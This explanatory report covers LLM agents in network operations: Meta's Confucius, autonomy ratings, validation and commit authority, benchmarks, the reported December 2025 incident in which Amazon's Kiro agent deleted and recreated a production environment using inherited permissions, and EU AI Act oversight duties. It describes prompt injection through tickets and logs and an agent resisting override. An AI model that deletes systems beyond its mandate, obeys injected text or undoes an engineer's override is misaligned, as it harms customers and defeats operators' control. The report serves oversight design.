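By August 2025, Confucius had been operating for two years and had more than 60 applications, according to Wang and colleagues. A survey by Zhang and colleagues repeats these figures but takes them from Wang and colleagues' paper, so it does not independently confirm them.

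The figures are good evidence that teams at Meta find the framework useful, because software that constantly produced unusable plans would be unlikely to last two years and attract 60 applications. But the total of 60 doesn't separate applications that answer questions about the network from those that change routes, and only those that change routes could cause an outage.

Adoption is also weak evidence of safety. To judge safety, an operator would need to know how many plans were faulty, how many of those validation caught, what happened after the rest took effect, and how often engineers rejected a plan that had passed validation.

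### Five scales for one system

Zhang and colleagues grade systems on five scales because a single level of autonomy would hide much of what distinguishes Confucius from older network software. The telecom industry's autonomy levels correspond mainly to one of these scales, control delegation.

| Scale | What it describes | Rating of Confucius |
|---|---|---|
| Decision logic, D0 to D3 | How the system reaches a decision | D3: compares alternatives and plans several steps ahead |
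| Adaptability, A0 to A3 | How its behaviour changes over time | A1: people select or adjust its settings |
| Knowledge, K0 to K3 | What it can find out about the network | K3: also uses documents and past incidents |
| Control delegation, C0 to C4 | How much authority it has | C2: does routine work within set limits |
| Interface, I0 to I3 | How people and other systems communicate with it | I2: accepts goals instead of device commands |

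The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they do not consider a higher rating always better. For instance, a goal written in a strict format may be safer than a conversation because software can check it for mistakes.

The scale for control delegation bears most directly on the operator.

| Rating | What the system may do | Operator's usual position |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Inform or assist people, who choose and approve every substantive action | Does the work |
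| C1 | Propose actions and carry them out after approval | In the loop |
| C2 | Handle routine tasks within limits and pass on unusual or risky ones | On the loop for routine tasks |
| C3 | Decide and act more widely without approval for each action, within policy and safety limits | On the loop, if someone is watching |
| C4 | Govern itself within a declared area, following people's general goals | Out of the loop for individual actions |

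A system can rank high on one scale and low on another. Zhang and colleagues place B4, Google's software for routing traffic between data centres, at about D1 for decision logic, well below Confucius, but give both systems C2 for control delegation. B4 optimises traffic using explicit goals and a model of the network, so engineers can state in advance what it should achieve and check whether it did. A language model can handle a much wider range of requests, which makes it harder to test in advance.

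### Planning a change and committing it

Zhang and colleagues distinguish proposing a change from "commit authority", the authority to approve a proposal for use on the live network. They find that current designs, including Confucius, keep this authority outside the language model. The C2 rating means that Confucius can carry out approved procedures but cannot authorize its own changes to the network.

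In the reference design, the language model gathers evidence and writes a proposal. Separate software checks it, and a rejected proposal goes back with an explanation of what failed. If the proposal passes and is approved, the existing management systems apply the change, in stages where appropriate, and monitor for signs that they should undo it. They also save a record that links the original request to the evidence, the checks, the approval and the outcome.

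The checks look for different kinds of mistakes. For the router upgrade, they might ask:

- whether each command has the correct format
- whether the change breaks a fixed rule, such as a limit of one router out of service per site
- whether every data centre can still reach the others
- whether any link would be overloaded, according to a simulation.

A proposal to shut down a second router at a quiet time of night might pass all of these checks except the fixed rule. That rule would protect the site if a third router failed an hour later.

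In this design, either an operator or an established authorisation process may approve a proposal, so commit authority does not have to belong to a person. A company could deny the language model any authority and still have no person review its proposals, if software approved every one that passed the checks. Approval would then depend only on the checks, which can fail, as Facebook's audit tool did in 2021.

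The number of harmful changes that reach the network depends on both the model and the checks. If 5% of an agent's 1,000 proposals are faulty and the checks miss 10% of those, five harmful changes get through. If a better model halves the share of faulty proposals to 2.5%, the company may decide that it can skip the slow simulation. If the checks then miss 30% of the faulty proposals, seven or eight harmful changes get through, which is more than with the worse model.

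Engineers also have to enforce the separation through access rights. An agent that inherits an engineer's permissions, as Amazon's Kiro did in December 2025, may be able to commit a change even if it is only assigned to plan.

Other systems divide the work at different points. The table uses the descriptions and ratings by Zhang and colleagues.

| System | What the language model contributes | Who or what acts on it | Rating | Status |
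|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetAssistant | Matches an engineer's question to a set diagnostic routine | The engineer | C0 | In production |
| BiAn, at Alibaba Cloud | Ranks the devices most likely to have failed and explains why | The engineer | C0 | In production |
| OSS-GPT | Plans a series of requests to management systems | The agent, but a person must validate any request that changes a service | C1 | Prototype |
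| Confucius | Builds and coordinates a workflow | Existing tools, after validation | C2 | In production |
| LeJIT | States a problem in a form that a solver can use | The solver, which enforces the constraints | C0 | Prototype |

No language-model system in Zhang and colleagues' comparison has a rating above C2, and they conclude that the evidence does not yet justify giving such agents direct authority over a live network from start to finish. Three of the eight researchers work for Nokia Bell Labs, part of a company that sells network equipment, so they have no obvious interest in discouraging automation. A draft framework from the internet standards body IETF (2026) also treats language-model agents as decision support, though it is not a standard.

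### Slow plans and fast control

Some network decisions must be made faster than a language model, let alone a person, can make them. *From Intent to Infrastructure* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for future mobile networks that use the same radio equipment for communication and radar. In this design, a language model makes the plans, and established algorithms control the equipment from moment to moment.

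The model first turns an engineer's request into a structured list of goals and limits, then divides the work into tasks. Next, it builds a graph that gives the algorithm for each task and limits on quantities such as delay and power. Other software assigns the tasks to devices and checks the limits again before it sends any commands. If it finds a violation, it returns only the affected part of the plan to the model. Unlike Meta's workflow graphs, this graph includes feedback, because the network has to keep responding to its own measurements.

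Once the network is running, the response depends on how serious a problem is.

| Problem | Response | Decided by | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief drop in performance | Adjust power or direction within the planned range | Conventional algorithms | Milliseconds |
| Lasting drop in performance | Revise the affected part of the plan | Language model | Seconds |
| Lost equipment or a new mission | Make a new plan | Language model | Minutes |

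The researchers tested the design in a 300-second simulation of a search for earthquake survivors. Four drones searched with radar and two others relayed data. After 80 seconds, metal debris began to interfere with the radar in one area, and after 200 seconds a drone ran out of power just as a new order arrived. The score combined the chance of detecting survivors with the speed of communication.

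| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Language model plans, algorithms control | 0.524 |
| Language model makes every decision, taking about 3 seconds each time | 0.519 |
| Trained agents | 0.507 |
| Fixed settings | 0.498 |
| If-then rules | 0.487 |

The proposed design did best, but only about 1% better than asking the model directly and 5% better than keeping the settings fixed. An average may understate the benefit of speed, because a three-second delay matters mostly just after a disruption, and there were only two disruptions in five minutes. The if-then rules did worse than fixed settings because they responded to the debris by giving more resources to the radar, which could no longer use them well. The language model moved resources to communication instead. This gives some support to using a model for unusual situations, but a single simulated mission cannot show how it would perform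 in a working network.

The separation also affects what a person can supervise. An engineer could review a plan that takes minutes to prepare, but probably not a revision that takes seconds. She would have to set limits on quick revisions beforehand. She would also have to check the ranges in the original plan, because the fast algorithms follow them. If the model allows too much transmission power, the algorithms may interfere with a neighbouring network within milliseconds.

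Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the model may produce different plans from the same request. They recommend that the system return to a tested default when a plan looks abnormal, and that engineers be able to inspect and override plans.

### An override that depends on the agent

*A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (Sifakis, Li and colleagues, 2025) specifies in more detail how an engineer would communicate with an agent. The researchers, from the French laboratory Verimag and the equipment maker Huawei, propose an interface with a dashboard that shows alarms, performance and equipment status. An engineer can use the interface to set goals in ordinary language, ask questions, give feedback or enter commands directly. A language model answers some of the questions, while a rule-based system and specialised prediction software answer others.

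They divide the remaining work by how often an event occurs and how urgent it is. The agent responds immediately to frequent or urgent events. If a port fails on a customer's private line, for example, the receiving equipment switches to a backup route. A slower part of the agent deals with risks that do not yet affect service, such as an ageing cable. People handle the rare, less urgent events and anything the agent cannot. They would therefore get little practice at the hardest problems, as Bainbridge warned.

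Sifakis and colleagues want people to keep the authority to take full control whenever they think it necessary. In their design, however, the agent's own decision-making module carries out the engineer's direct commands, and the dashboard gets its information from the agent's store of knowledge. Engineers also reach individual pieces of equipment through the management system rather than directly. If the agent or the management system fails, the engineer may lose her view of the network and her means of correcting it at the same time, as happened at Facebook.

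The architecture is a proposal, and a company that builds it could add the missing protection. It could give engineers out-of-band access to the equipment and a second display that takes measurements directly from the devices. The engineers could then stop the agent without its cooperation.

### Checking a change without relying on the agent

Logs and tickets may contain text that an attacker wrote, and a language model may treat that text as an instruction. Zhang and colleagues consider this more than an ordinary security problem because it can undermine the limits on an agent's authority. Anyone who can direct an agent's actions by writing a ticket has some of that agent's authority.

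They recommend restricting what each tool can do, isolating the operations that change the network, and preserving the origin, or provenance, of every piece of evidence. A useful record would show which system produced a signal, when, and who could write to it. For example, an agent could use a customer's ticket as a reason to investigate a slow connection, while the software refused to accept any router command or account name from the ticket. An authenticated measurement from a router could count as stronger evidence than the ticket.

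Provenance doesn't guarantee that a signal is correct. An intruder who controls a router can make it send false measurements with a genuine signature. Accurate information also goes out of date. Zhang and colleagues point out that a network map or a ticket may be reliable only for a certain time or part of the network, so the software needs information about when to stop using it.

Validation offers more protection if it doesn't depend on the agent's own account. For example, an agent might propose shutting down a link and wrongly report that the link carries no traffic, because it misread a log or followed an attacker's text. A validator would miss the error if it read only the proposal, but would catch it by reading the traffic counters itself. Comparing the counters at both ends of the link would be better still, since a single faulty or compromised router could mislead both the agent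 and the validator.

After the change, too, something other than the agent should check whether its repair worked. Test messages from elsewhere in the network can show whether customers' traffic is getting through, and the software that decides whether to undo the change should use those results. Engineers should also keep the agent from editing the validator's rules or the record of its own actions.

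### What a benchmark score can justify

Researchers are developing benchmarks for network agents. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (April 2026) covers repairing faulty configurations. *NetConfArena* (August 2026) is an executable benchmark for agents that configure networks in a closed loop. Running a configuration is a better test than comparing its text with a reference answer, because two very different configurations can work equally well and one wrong digit can disconnect a site.

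An older benchmark, NetConfEval, tests whether language models can turn ordinary language into network configurations. Another, IntentOpt, tests whether a model can state an engineer's goal as a mathematical problem for a solver. Zhang and colleagues say IntentOpt's results show that the model's problem must run, have a solution and match the request, not just look plausible. They rate both benchmarks C0 for control delegation. A high score on either would be a reason to trust an agent's drafts more, but not to let the agent apply them.

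Long workflows are harder than individual tasks. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and mistakes are independent, it completes ten steps without a mistake about 82% of the time, and twenty steps about 67% of the time. Validation between steps can improve these rates by catching mistakes early. But language models may lose track of earlier results during a long task, so a mistake in one step can make later mistakes more likely.

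A single success rate can also favour the wrong agent. Suppose two agents are tested on 100 faults. One attempts every repair and gets 90 right and 10 wrong. The other attempts only the 80 repairs it is most confident about, gets 78 right and 2 wrong, and leaves 20 to an engineer. The first has the higher success rate, but the second makes a fifth as many harmful changes. If a wrong repair is more than two and a half times as bad as handing a fault to an engineer, the cautious agent is the better choice. Its advantage depends on it being less confident about the repairs it would get wrong.

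Zhang and colleagues recommend tests closer to real operations for deciding whether to give an agent more authority. Engineers can replay past incidents, run the agent beside a live network without letting it act, or introduce faults into a copy of the network. They should also give the agent incomplete or outdated information and see whether the checks detect the problem before it proposes a change. Tests of an agent that can affect the network should cover permissions, approvals and recovery as well as the repair itself. Engineers should repeat the relevant tests after an update to the model, its instructions or its documents, and reduce the agent's authority if it fails.

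## Amazon's Kiro, December 2025: an agent with an engineer's permissions

In mid-December 2025, according to the Financial Times, an AWS agent called Kiro chose a change to a live system and carried it out. Meta's Confucius, by contrast, can plan a network change but has no authority to commit it. Kiro is a coding tool that Amazon had launched that July. It turns an engineer's request into a detailed specification and then into working code, and it can take actions on the engineer's behalf.

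Amazon disputes the newspaper's explanation, and its own review is internal. But in both accounts, an AI tool was working for an engineer who had broader permissions than intended.

### Two accounts of one outage

The newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises what they said. Engineers let Kiro make certain changes, and it decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees also described an earlier incident involving Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon coding assistant. One senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

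An environment is the set of servers, settings and data that a program runs on. Engineers often rebuild a test environment from scratch to remove faults they haven't located. Doing this in production, the system that customers use, cuts off the service until the new environment works.

Amazon replied with a public statement in February 2026. The table compares the two accounts and includes details that Amazon gave to reporters.

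| Point | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | User error, in the form of misconfigured access controls |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Extent | A system that customers use | AWS Cost Explorer, in one of two regions in mainland China |
| Involvement of AI | Engineers let the agent act without intervention | A coincidence |
| Second incident | Yes, at AWS | Not at AWS |

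Cost Explorer shows customers what they are spending on AWS. Losing it is inconvenient but doesn't stop their servers or databases. Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption. The outage was far smaller than the one in October.

The accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested, and they differ mainly over whether to blame the permissions or the agent's choice. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

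### How Kiro got the engineer's permissions

In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can use. When a service receives a command, it checks whether the role used to send it allows the action. If an agent uses an engineer's role, the service checks the agent's commands the same way it checks the engineer's.

Amazon says the engineer's role was misconfigured and gave "broader permissions than expected". According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them that person's permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests it was not always mandatory before.

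The deletion was possible because someone had given the engineer too much access, Kiro inherited it, and no colleague had to agree before Kiro used it. An engineer might have too much access for years without noticing, because she never tries the commands she isn't supposed to use, but an agent looking for a remedy may try any command that seems to help.

In its defence, Amazon told CRN for *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* that users configure which actions Kiro may take, and that by default it asks for authorisation before taking any. Either the engineer had switched off these requests and nobody reviewed the deletion, or Kiro asked and the engineer agreed, perhaps without realising that the environment was live. Amazon has not said which happened. A stricter default would help in the first case, while the second calls for a clearer request or another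 reviewer.

A default request also relies on the person who wants the job finished. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software. In the survey, 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. The survey covered code, not production commands, but it suggests that distrust alone does not make people check.

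### Three arrangements

A company can let an agent inherit its user's permissions or give it a separate identity with narrower permissions. In either case, the company can also require a second person to approve destructive actions.

| Arrangement | What it would have done in December | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited permissions | Nothing, since this was the arrangement in use | The agent gains every excess permission its user has |
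| Own narrower identity | Refused the deletion, if the identity did not allow it | Someone configures the identity too broadly |
| Second approver | Given a colleague the chance to reject the deletion | The colleague agrees without understanding it |

Letting an agent inherit its user's permissions is convenient because nobody has to work out in advance what the agent needs. It also means that the agent can do much more damage when a senior engineer uses it than when a new employee does.

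If Kiro has its own identity, a company can let it read logs and edit code but not delete anything in production. Under those limits, Kiro would have reported that it lacked permission, and the engineer would have had to delete the environment by hand or find another remedy. A separate identity also lets investigators see in the records whether a person or an agent issued a command.

However, Amazon blames a misconfigured role, and an agent's identity can be misconfigured too. Companies can reduce this risk by allowing an action only if both the agent's identity and the user's role permit it. Suppose 2% of agent identities and 2% of user roles wrongly allow deletions in production. If the mistakes are independent, both would allow a deletion in only 0.04% of cases. The benefit would be much smaller if a team copied both from one faulty template.

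How narrow an agent's permissions can be depends on its job. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that Kiro's own developers use to investigate alarms. It has read-only access to AWS accounts, and the engineer on call decides what to do with its findings. In one case it delivered a diagnosis less than 14 minutes after an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. Reading makes up 96.9% of its tool calls. An engineer could not approve every call during an incident, but might manage to approve the roughly 31 in 1,000 that do something else. The post shows that a useful agent can work without an engineer's full permissions, although it promotes Amazon's product, and an agent that repairs systems would need more access than one that investigates them.

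A second approver helps when the agent does need to make a destructive change. In December, a colleague might have asked why a fault in Cost Explorer required deleting the environment, or whether there was a tested way to restore it. But she would have needed a request that named the live system, described what customers would lose and estimated how long rebuilding would take, because a request to "recreate the environment" could sound like routine work. Even with a clear request, she might have deferred to the agent, as many analysts in Bono's trial did.

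The company also has to define "destructive" by an action's effect, because a command that doesn't contain the word "delete" can still cause customers to lose the service. For example, an agent might leave an environment in place but reduce its servers to zero or overwrite its data.

Amazon's new rule, "peer review for production access", may differ from this arrangement. It could mean that a colleague reviews each risky change, or only that a colleague approves an engineer's access. If the colleague approves only two hours of access, an agent with the engineer's permissions could still delete an environment in that time.

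Of the three, the narrower identity would have been the most reliable protection in December, because it would have worked even if everyone involved had misjudged the situation. A second approver would still be useful for the few destructive actions an agent's job requires.

### Whether any tool could have done it

Amazon said that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action". This is correct as far as permissions go. A script or a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, and a mistyped command caused the S3 outage in 2017. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, with or without AI.

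But permissions only make an action possible, and how often it happens depends on what the person or agent chooses to do. An engineer with too much access might never consider deleting a live system to fix a fault in it. According to the newspaper's sources, Kiro considered that the best course. If they are right, both the permissions and Kiro's choice explain the deletion.

Amazon also claimed that the involvement of AI was a coincidence. The company said it had not seen evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures, and two incidents are too few to settle the question. Jacobs writes in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that Amazon reportedly wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. As use grows, more outages will involve AI even if it is no more dangerous than other tools.

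A fair test would compare outages per change for agents and for people. Suppose 10 of 20 outages involved agents. If agents made half of all changes, they were no riskier than people. If they made only a tenth, they were nine times as risky. Amazon would also have to compare similar jobs, because engineers may give agents the easier ones.

An agent with the same error rate as an engineer can be more dangerous because it works faster. Suppose one production change in 10,000 destroys something important. An engineer who makes 10 changes a day would cause such an accident about once every 1,000 working days, while an agent that makes 500 a day would cause one about every 20 days.

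AWS similarly advises its own customers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow. It warns that the effects of misconfigured permissions spread quickly because agents work at machine speed, and it names Kiro among the tools its security principles cover. By that standard, a company that gives an agent an engineer's role should expect the agent to use permissions the engineer never would. The term "user error" is accurate about the role but leaves out the decision to let the agent inherit it.

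The Decoder argues that adding safeguards only after the incident does not fit well with Amazon's explanation. This objection is weak, since peer review would be a sensible response to a mistake with any tool. AWS also introduced staff training, which Jacobs reports covered the use of its AI tools. The training is slightly better evidence that the company saw something specific to AI in the incident.

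### Bad advice from an old wiki

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. Someone removed the reference before the meeting about the incidents, perhaps because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

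*2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates another Amazon rebuttal to 11 March. In that rebuttal, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have.

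Giving the agent an identity with narrower permissions would not have prevented this, because the engineer made the change. A second reviewer could have caught the mistake if she knew the wiki was out of date. Limiting how much a single change can affect would have reduced the damage even if nobody spotted the mistake. Kiro's developers also address the source of the problem. When an engineer corrects their triage agent, the agent updates the documentation that misled it.

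Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the website's infrastructure, told staff to expect "controlled friction" in changes to the most important retail systems. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems* puts their number at about 335. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Both statements can be true if the temporary rules apply to every change, including those engineers write by hand.

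### Separate identities for agents

A year after the Kiro incident, AWS announced IAM for Agents. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* explains that IAM for Agents gives an agent its own identity, which other systems can verify cryptographically, so the agent need not use a human employee's permissions. AWS already had tools of this kind, including a feature for customers' agents, announced in December 2025, the month of the incident, that operates outside the agent's code and blocks unauthorised actions.

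Verifying an agent's identity proves which agent is making a request, but the company must still decide what that agent may do. If it copies an engineer's permissions to the agent's new identity, the agent can do as much damage as before.

AWS also wants customers to rely less on approving agents' actions one by one, which its chief executive, Matt Garman, said limits the agents' usefulness. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a new service, Greenlight, that uses mathematical logic to prove that an agent will stay within set rules. AWS says companies will have to test each rule only once. Greenlight enforces the rules outside the agent, so the agent cannot bypass them.

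For a rule such as "never delete a production environment", this could be more dependable than a tired reviewer. But Greenlight can also derive rules from how a company's agents have behaved. If those agents have routinely used engineers' full permissions, someone needs to check that the new rules do not allow them to continue. A proof also depends on accurate information about the network. If an engineer has labelled a live system as a test copy, an agent can delete it without breaking the rule.

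## The EU AI Act: what the law requires of human oversight

Amazon itself chose which safeguards to add after the Kiro incident. In the European Union, the AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty, but only for high-risk AI systems. It divides the work between the provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A carrier that builds and uses its own agent is both. It first has to work out whether the agent counts as high-risk.

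The Act entered into force in August 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) later postponed the oversight duties and amended the definition that matters most for network agents. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026).

### When a network agent is high-risk

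Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including use as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, such as cloud computing centres.

Under the amended definition, a component can qualify either because its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or because its failure may endanger them. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the failure test can cover software that seems unrelated to safety. The amendments exclude AI used solely for the non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation and automation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

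The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, narrow the term "safety component" further. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* (ai-act-law.eu) describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property, but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A fire alarm fits this description because a data centre can run without one. Recital 55 also states that components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify.

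In May 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published draft guidelines on the high-risk classification. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the Commission would add the condition that the deployer be a "critical entity", a status organisations receive under a separate EU directive. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at one carrier and not at another. The provider might not know which case applies, since a deployer need not disclose its status and may simply demand a compliant product.

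The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### An agent that reroutes traffic

A carrier that is a critical entity might use an agent to maintain its service by moving traffic away from failed or overloaded links. Draft examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page put network optimisation, load prediction and trouble-ticket management outside the high-risk category. Much of the automation that carriers reported in 2026 would probably fall outside it too, because its purpose is also to maintain the service.

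The answer is less certain if the network carries emergency calls. An agent that routed them all onto a dead link could delay an ambulance. That failure seems to endanger health, which would make the agent a safety component whatever its purpose. However, recital 55 refers to failures that might directly put the physical integrity of the infrastructure at risk, and losing a call does not damage equipment.

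In its examples, the Commission excludes software that forecasts imbalances in an electricity grid because the link to harm is indirect, even though bad forecasts could affect the supply. But it includes a system that controls traffic lights, partly because a malfunction could obstruct ambulances.

An ordinary rerouting agent is probably not high-risk, but a carrier that handles emergency calls should not rely on this. If the provider sold the agent specifically to keep those calls connected, it would probably be high-risk, because its purpose would be to reduce a risk to people.

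### An agent that isolates infected machines

An agent whose only control is to isolate office laptops that it considers infected is almost certainly not high-risk, because its purpose is solely cybersecurity and a mistake endangers nobody.

The answer is less clear if the agent can also isolate a computer that controls cooling or electrical equipment. The Commission excludes software that monitors an energy company's networks for attacks, but the software in its example only alerts staff and operates independently of the systems that control the grid. An agent that wrongly disconnected one of those systems could cause physical damage.

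The exclusion for cybersecurity appears in recital 55, but neither the amended definition nor the new list of exclusions mentions it. A court could follow the recital and look at the agent's purpose, or follow the definition and look at what happens when the agent fails. The provider could avoid much of this uncertainty by making the agent technically unable to isolate such machines, which would also limit the damage a failure could cause.

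Leaving the final decision to a person does not determine whether a system is high-risk either. The Commission counts an electricity-grid anomaly detector as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdown procedures, but excludes a very similar detector whose findings a human operator checks. Both descriptions could easily fit the same product.

McCann FitzGerald notes that AI can also be high-risk when it is part of a regulated product, for example in civil aviation or rail, so an agent outside Annex III might still qualify.

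### When the duties begin

The duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council say they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time.

Many agents will be exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold or put into service at least one copy of a system before the deadline, it can keep supplying the same model without meeting the new requirements unless the design changes significantly. A carrier could therefore install an agent in 2029 that has none of the oversight features described below. According to McCann FitzGerald, systems that public authorities use must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

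This exemption suits equipment with a fixed design better than it suits software that changes every month. An agent might get a new language model or more permissions while keeping its name. Letting an agent make changes that it could previously only recommend should surely count as a significant change, but a routine update to its model is harder to classify.

The European Commission's draft guidelines cover only classification, and Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) reports that guidance on meeting the duties will follow. The Commission invited comments on the draft until 23 July, before formal adoption (*Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has its own handbook on oversight, *Human oversight guideline*.

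In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Operators can use it without first deciding whether their agent is high-risk, as they must to know their duties under the AI Act.

### Five things a person must be able to do

Article 14, the Act's central rule on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the rule as it stood on 27 July 2026.

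Article 14 allows an agent that manages a network to act without a person approving each action, provided an engineer supervises it and the system enables her to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 does not specify how to test whether a system enables the engineer to do the five things, but the earlier cases suggest some tests.

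The engineer must understand what the agent can and cannot do, and be able to monitor it for anomalies. A company could test this by giving the agent an outdated network map during an exercise and seeing whether the engineer notices. She should also be able to name conditions that make the agent unreliable, such as a missing health check. A signed record of attending a training course does not show that she understands these limits.

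**Awareness of automation bias.** The engineer must remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the agent advises and she decides. A warning on the screen might satisfy the wording, which covers her awareness and not her performance. But the analysts in Bono's trial knew roughly how often the agent was wrong and still frequently deferred to it. Better evidence would be a record of how many planted mistakes the team catches, and of changes to the review process when the team misses too many.

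**Interpreting the output.** If the agent reports "no traffic on link 12", the link could be idle or its counter could have stopped responding, and shutting the link down is safe only if it is idle. A company could show engineers past outputs like this and compare their interpretations with what had happened. Displaying confidence scores achieves only nominal compliance if nobody has checked that the scores are well calibrated.

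The engineer must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the agent, or to disregard, override or reverse what it does. The best evidence of this is a timed exercise on live equipment in which she reverses a change and the agent does not restore its own setting a minute later. The company should also check how often engineers override the agent in ordinary work, and whether they get into trouble for it. Some harm cannot be reversed, such as an emergency call that failed while traffic was on the wrong link, so the company still needs limits on what the agent may do.

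The engineer must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". AWS could safely freeze its address automation, but stopping an agent halfway through a change may be more dangerous. If the agent has closed one link but not yet opened its replacement, stopping it leaves customers with neither link. The stop procedure should therefore complete or undo the current change first.

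A company can test this by stopping the agent at awkward moments and checking the state of every device. It should repeat the test over out-of-band access with the main network down, because a stop button that works only over the network the agent manages would not have worked for Facebook's engineers during the 2021 outage.

### What the organisation has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. The table lists those most relevant to a control room, with suggested evidence for each.

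| Duty | Convincing evidence | Compliance on paper only |
|---|---|---|
| Use the system according to the provider's instructions | Someone compares the live settings with the instructions after every update | The instructions are in a shared folder |
| Assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support | The engineer on the night shift has stopped the agent in a drill and needs nobody's permission to do it again | The overseer is a manager who is asleep at night |
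| Ensure that input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative | Staff get an alarm when a measurement stops arriving or a map goes out of date | The company has a policy on data quality |
| Monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, and suspend use when it may present a risk | Staff have run the network without the agent and know whom to notify | The company has an incident form that nobody has used |
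| Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months | An engineer can reconstruct a change from five months ago | The logs exist, but nobody can tell which agent made a change |

Suspending an agent may be the hardest of these requirements in practice. A carrier that has let an agent run its network for three years may no longer have enough engineers who can do the work by hand. It could comply by switching the agent off, but could then have an outage. To suspend the agent safely, it has to keep engineers practised in manual work and decide in advance which tasks can wait.

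The duty to assign competent people also matters more since the amendments. The Act used to require all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now only have to take measures to support its development, without guaranteeing any particular level. The amendments did not change the stricter requirement in Article 26 that the people who oversee a high-risk system have the necessary competence.

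### Whether people can do what the law assigns them

Critics object that the Act relies on people to catch errors they may be unable to catch. An expert quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said that people do not always have the best judgement when evaluating AI decisions, partly because it is not always clear how a model reached its result. Bainbridge worried similarly about computers that decide too fast for anyone to check, in which case the engineer may serve mainly as someone to blame.

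Defenders of the Act can reply that Article 14 first requires the provider to design a system that people can oversee effectively. If no trained person could effectively oversee an agent, the provider has not met the requirement, however attentive the deployer's staff are. Oversight is also one of several requirements, and under Article 14 it is particularly important for risks that remain after the others have been applied.

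An agent's design can greatly affect how much damage an engineer is able to prevent. Suppose an agent can reconfigure 200 routers a minute, and an engineer needs five minutes to notice a faulty change, understand it and stop the agent. By then the fault is on 1,000 routers. Training might cut her response time to four minutes, but the fault would still reach 800. If the provider limits the agent to four routers a minute, the fault reaches only 20 in the original five minutes.

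The reply is persuasive about Article 14's aim, but the article's wording gives providers some room to avoid it. Providers must build oversight measures into the system only "when technically feasible", and they may instead identify measures for the deployer to carry out. A provider could leave out the limit on speed and write in the instructions that an engineer must watch the agent at all times. The deployer would then have to assign someone to constant monitoring, which Bainbridge found people cannot sustain.

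Regulators could prevent this by reading the word "effectively" strictly and asking providers for results from exercises with real engineers, including how long the engineers took to stop the agent and how many changes it had made by then. A deployer can ask for the same results before buying the agent, without waiting for regulators, even if the agent turns out not to be high-risk.
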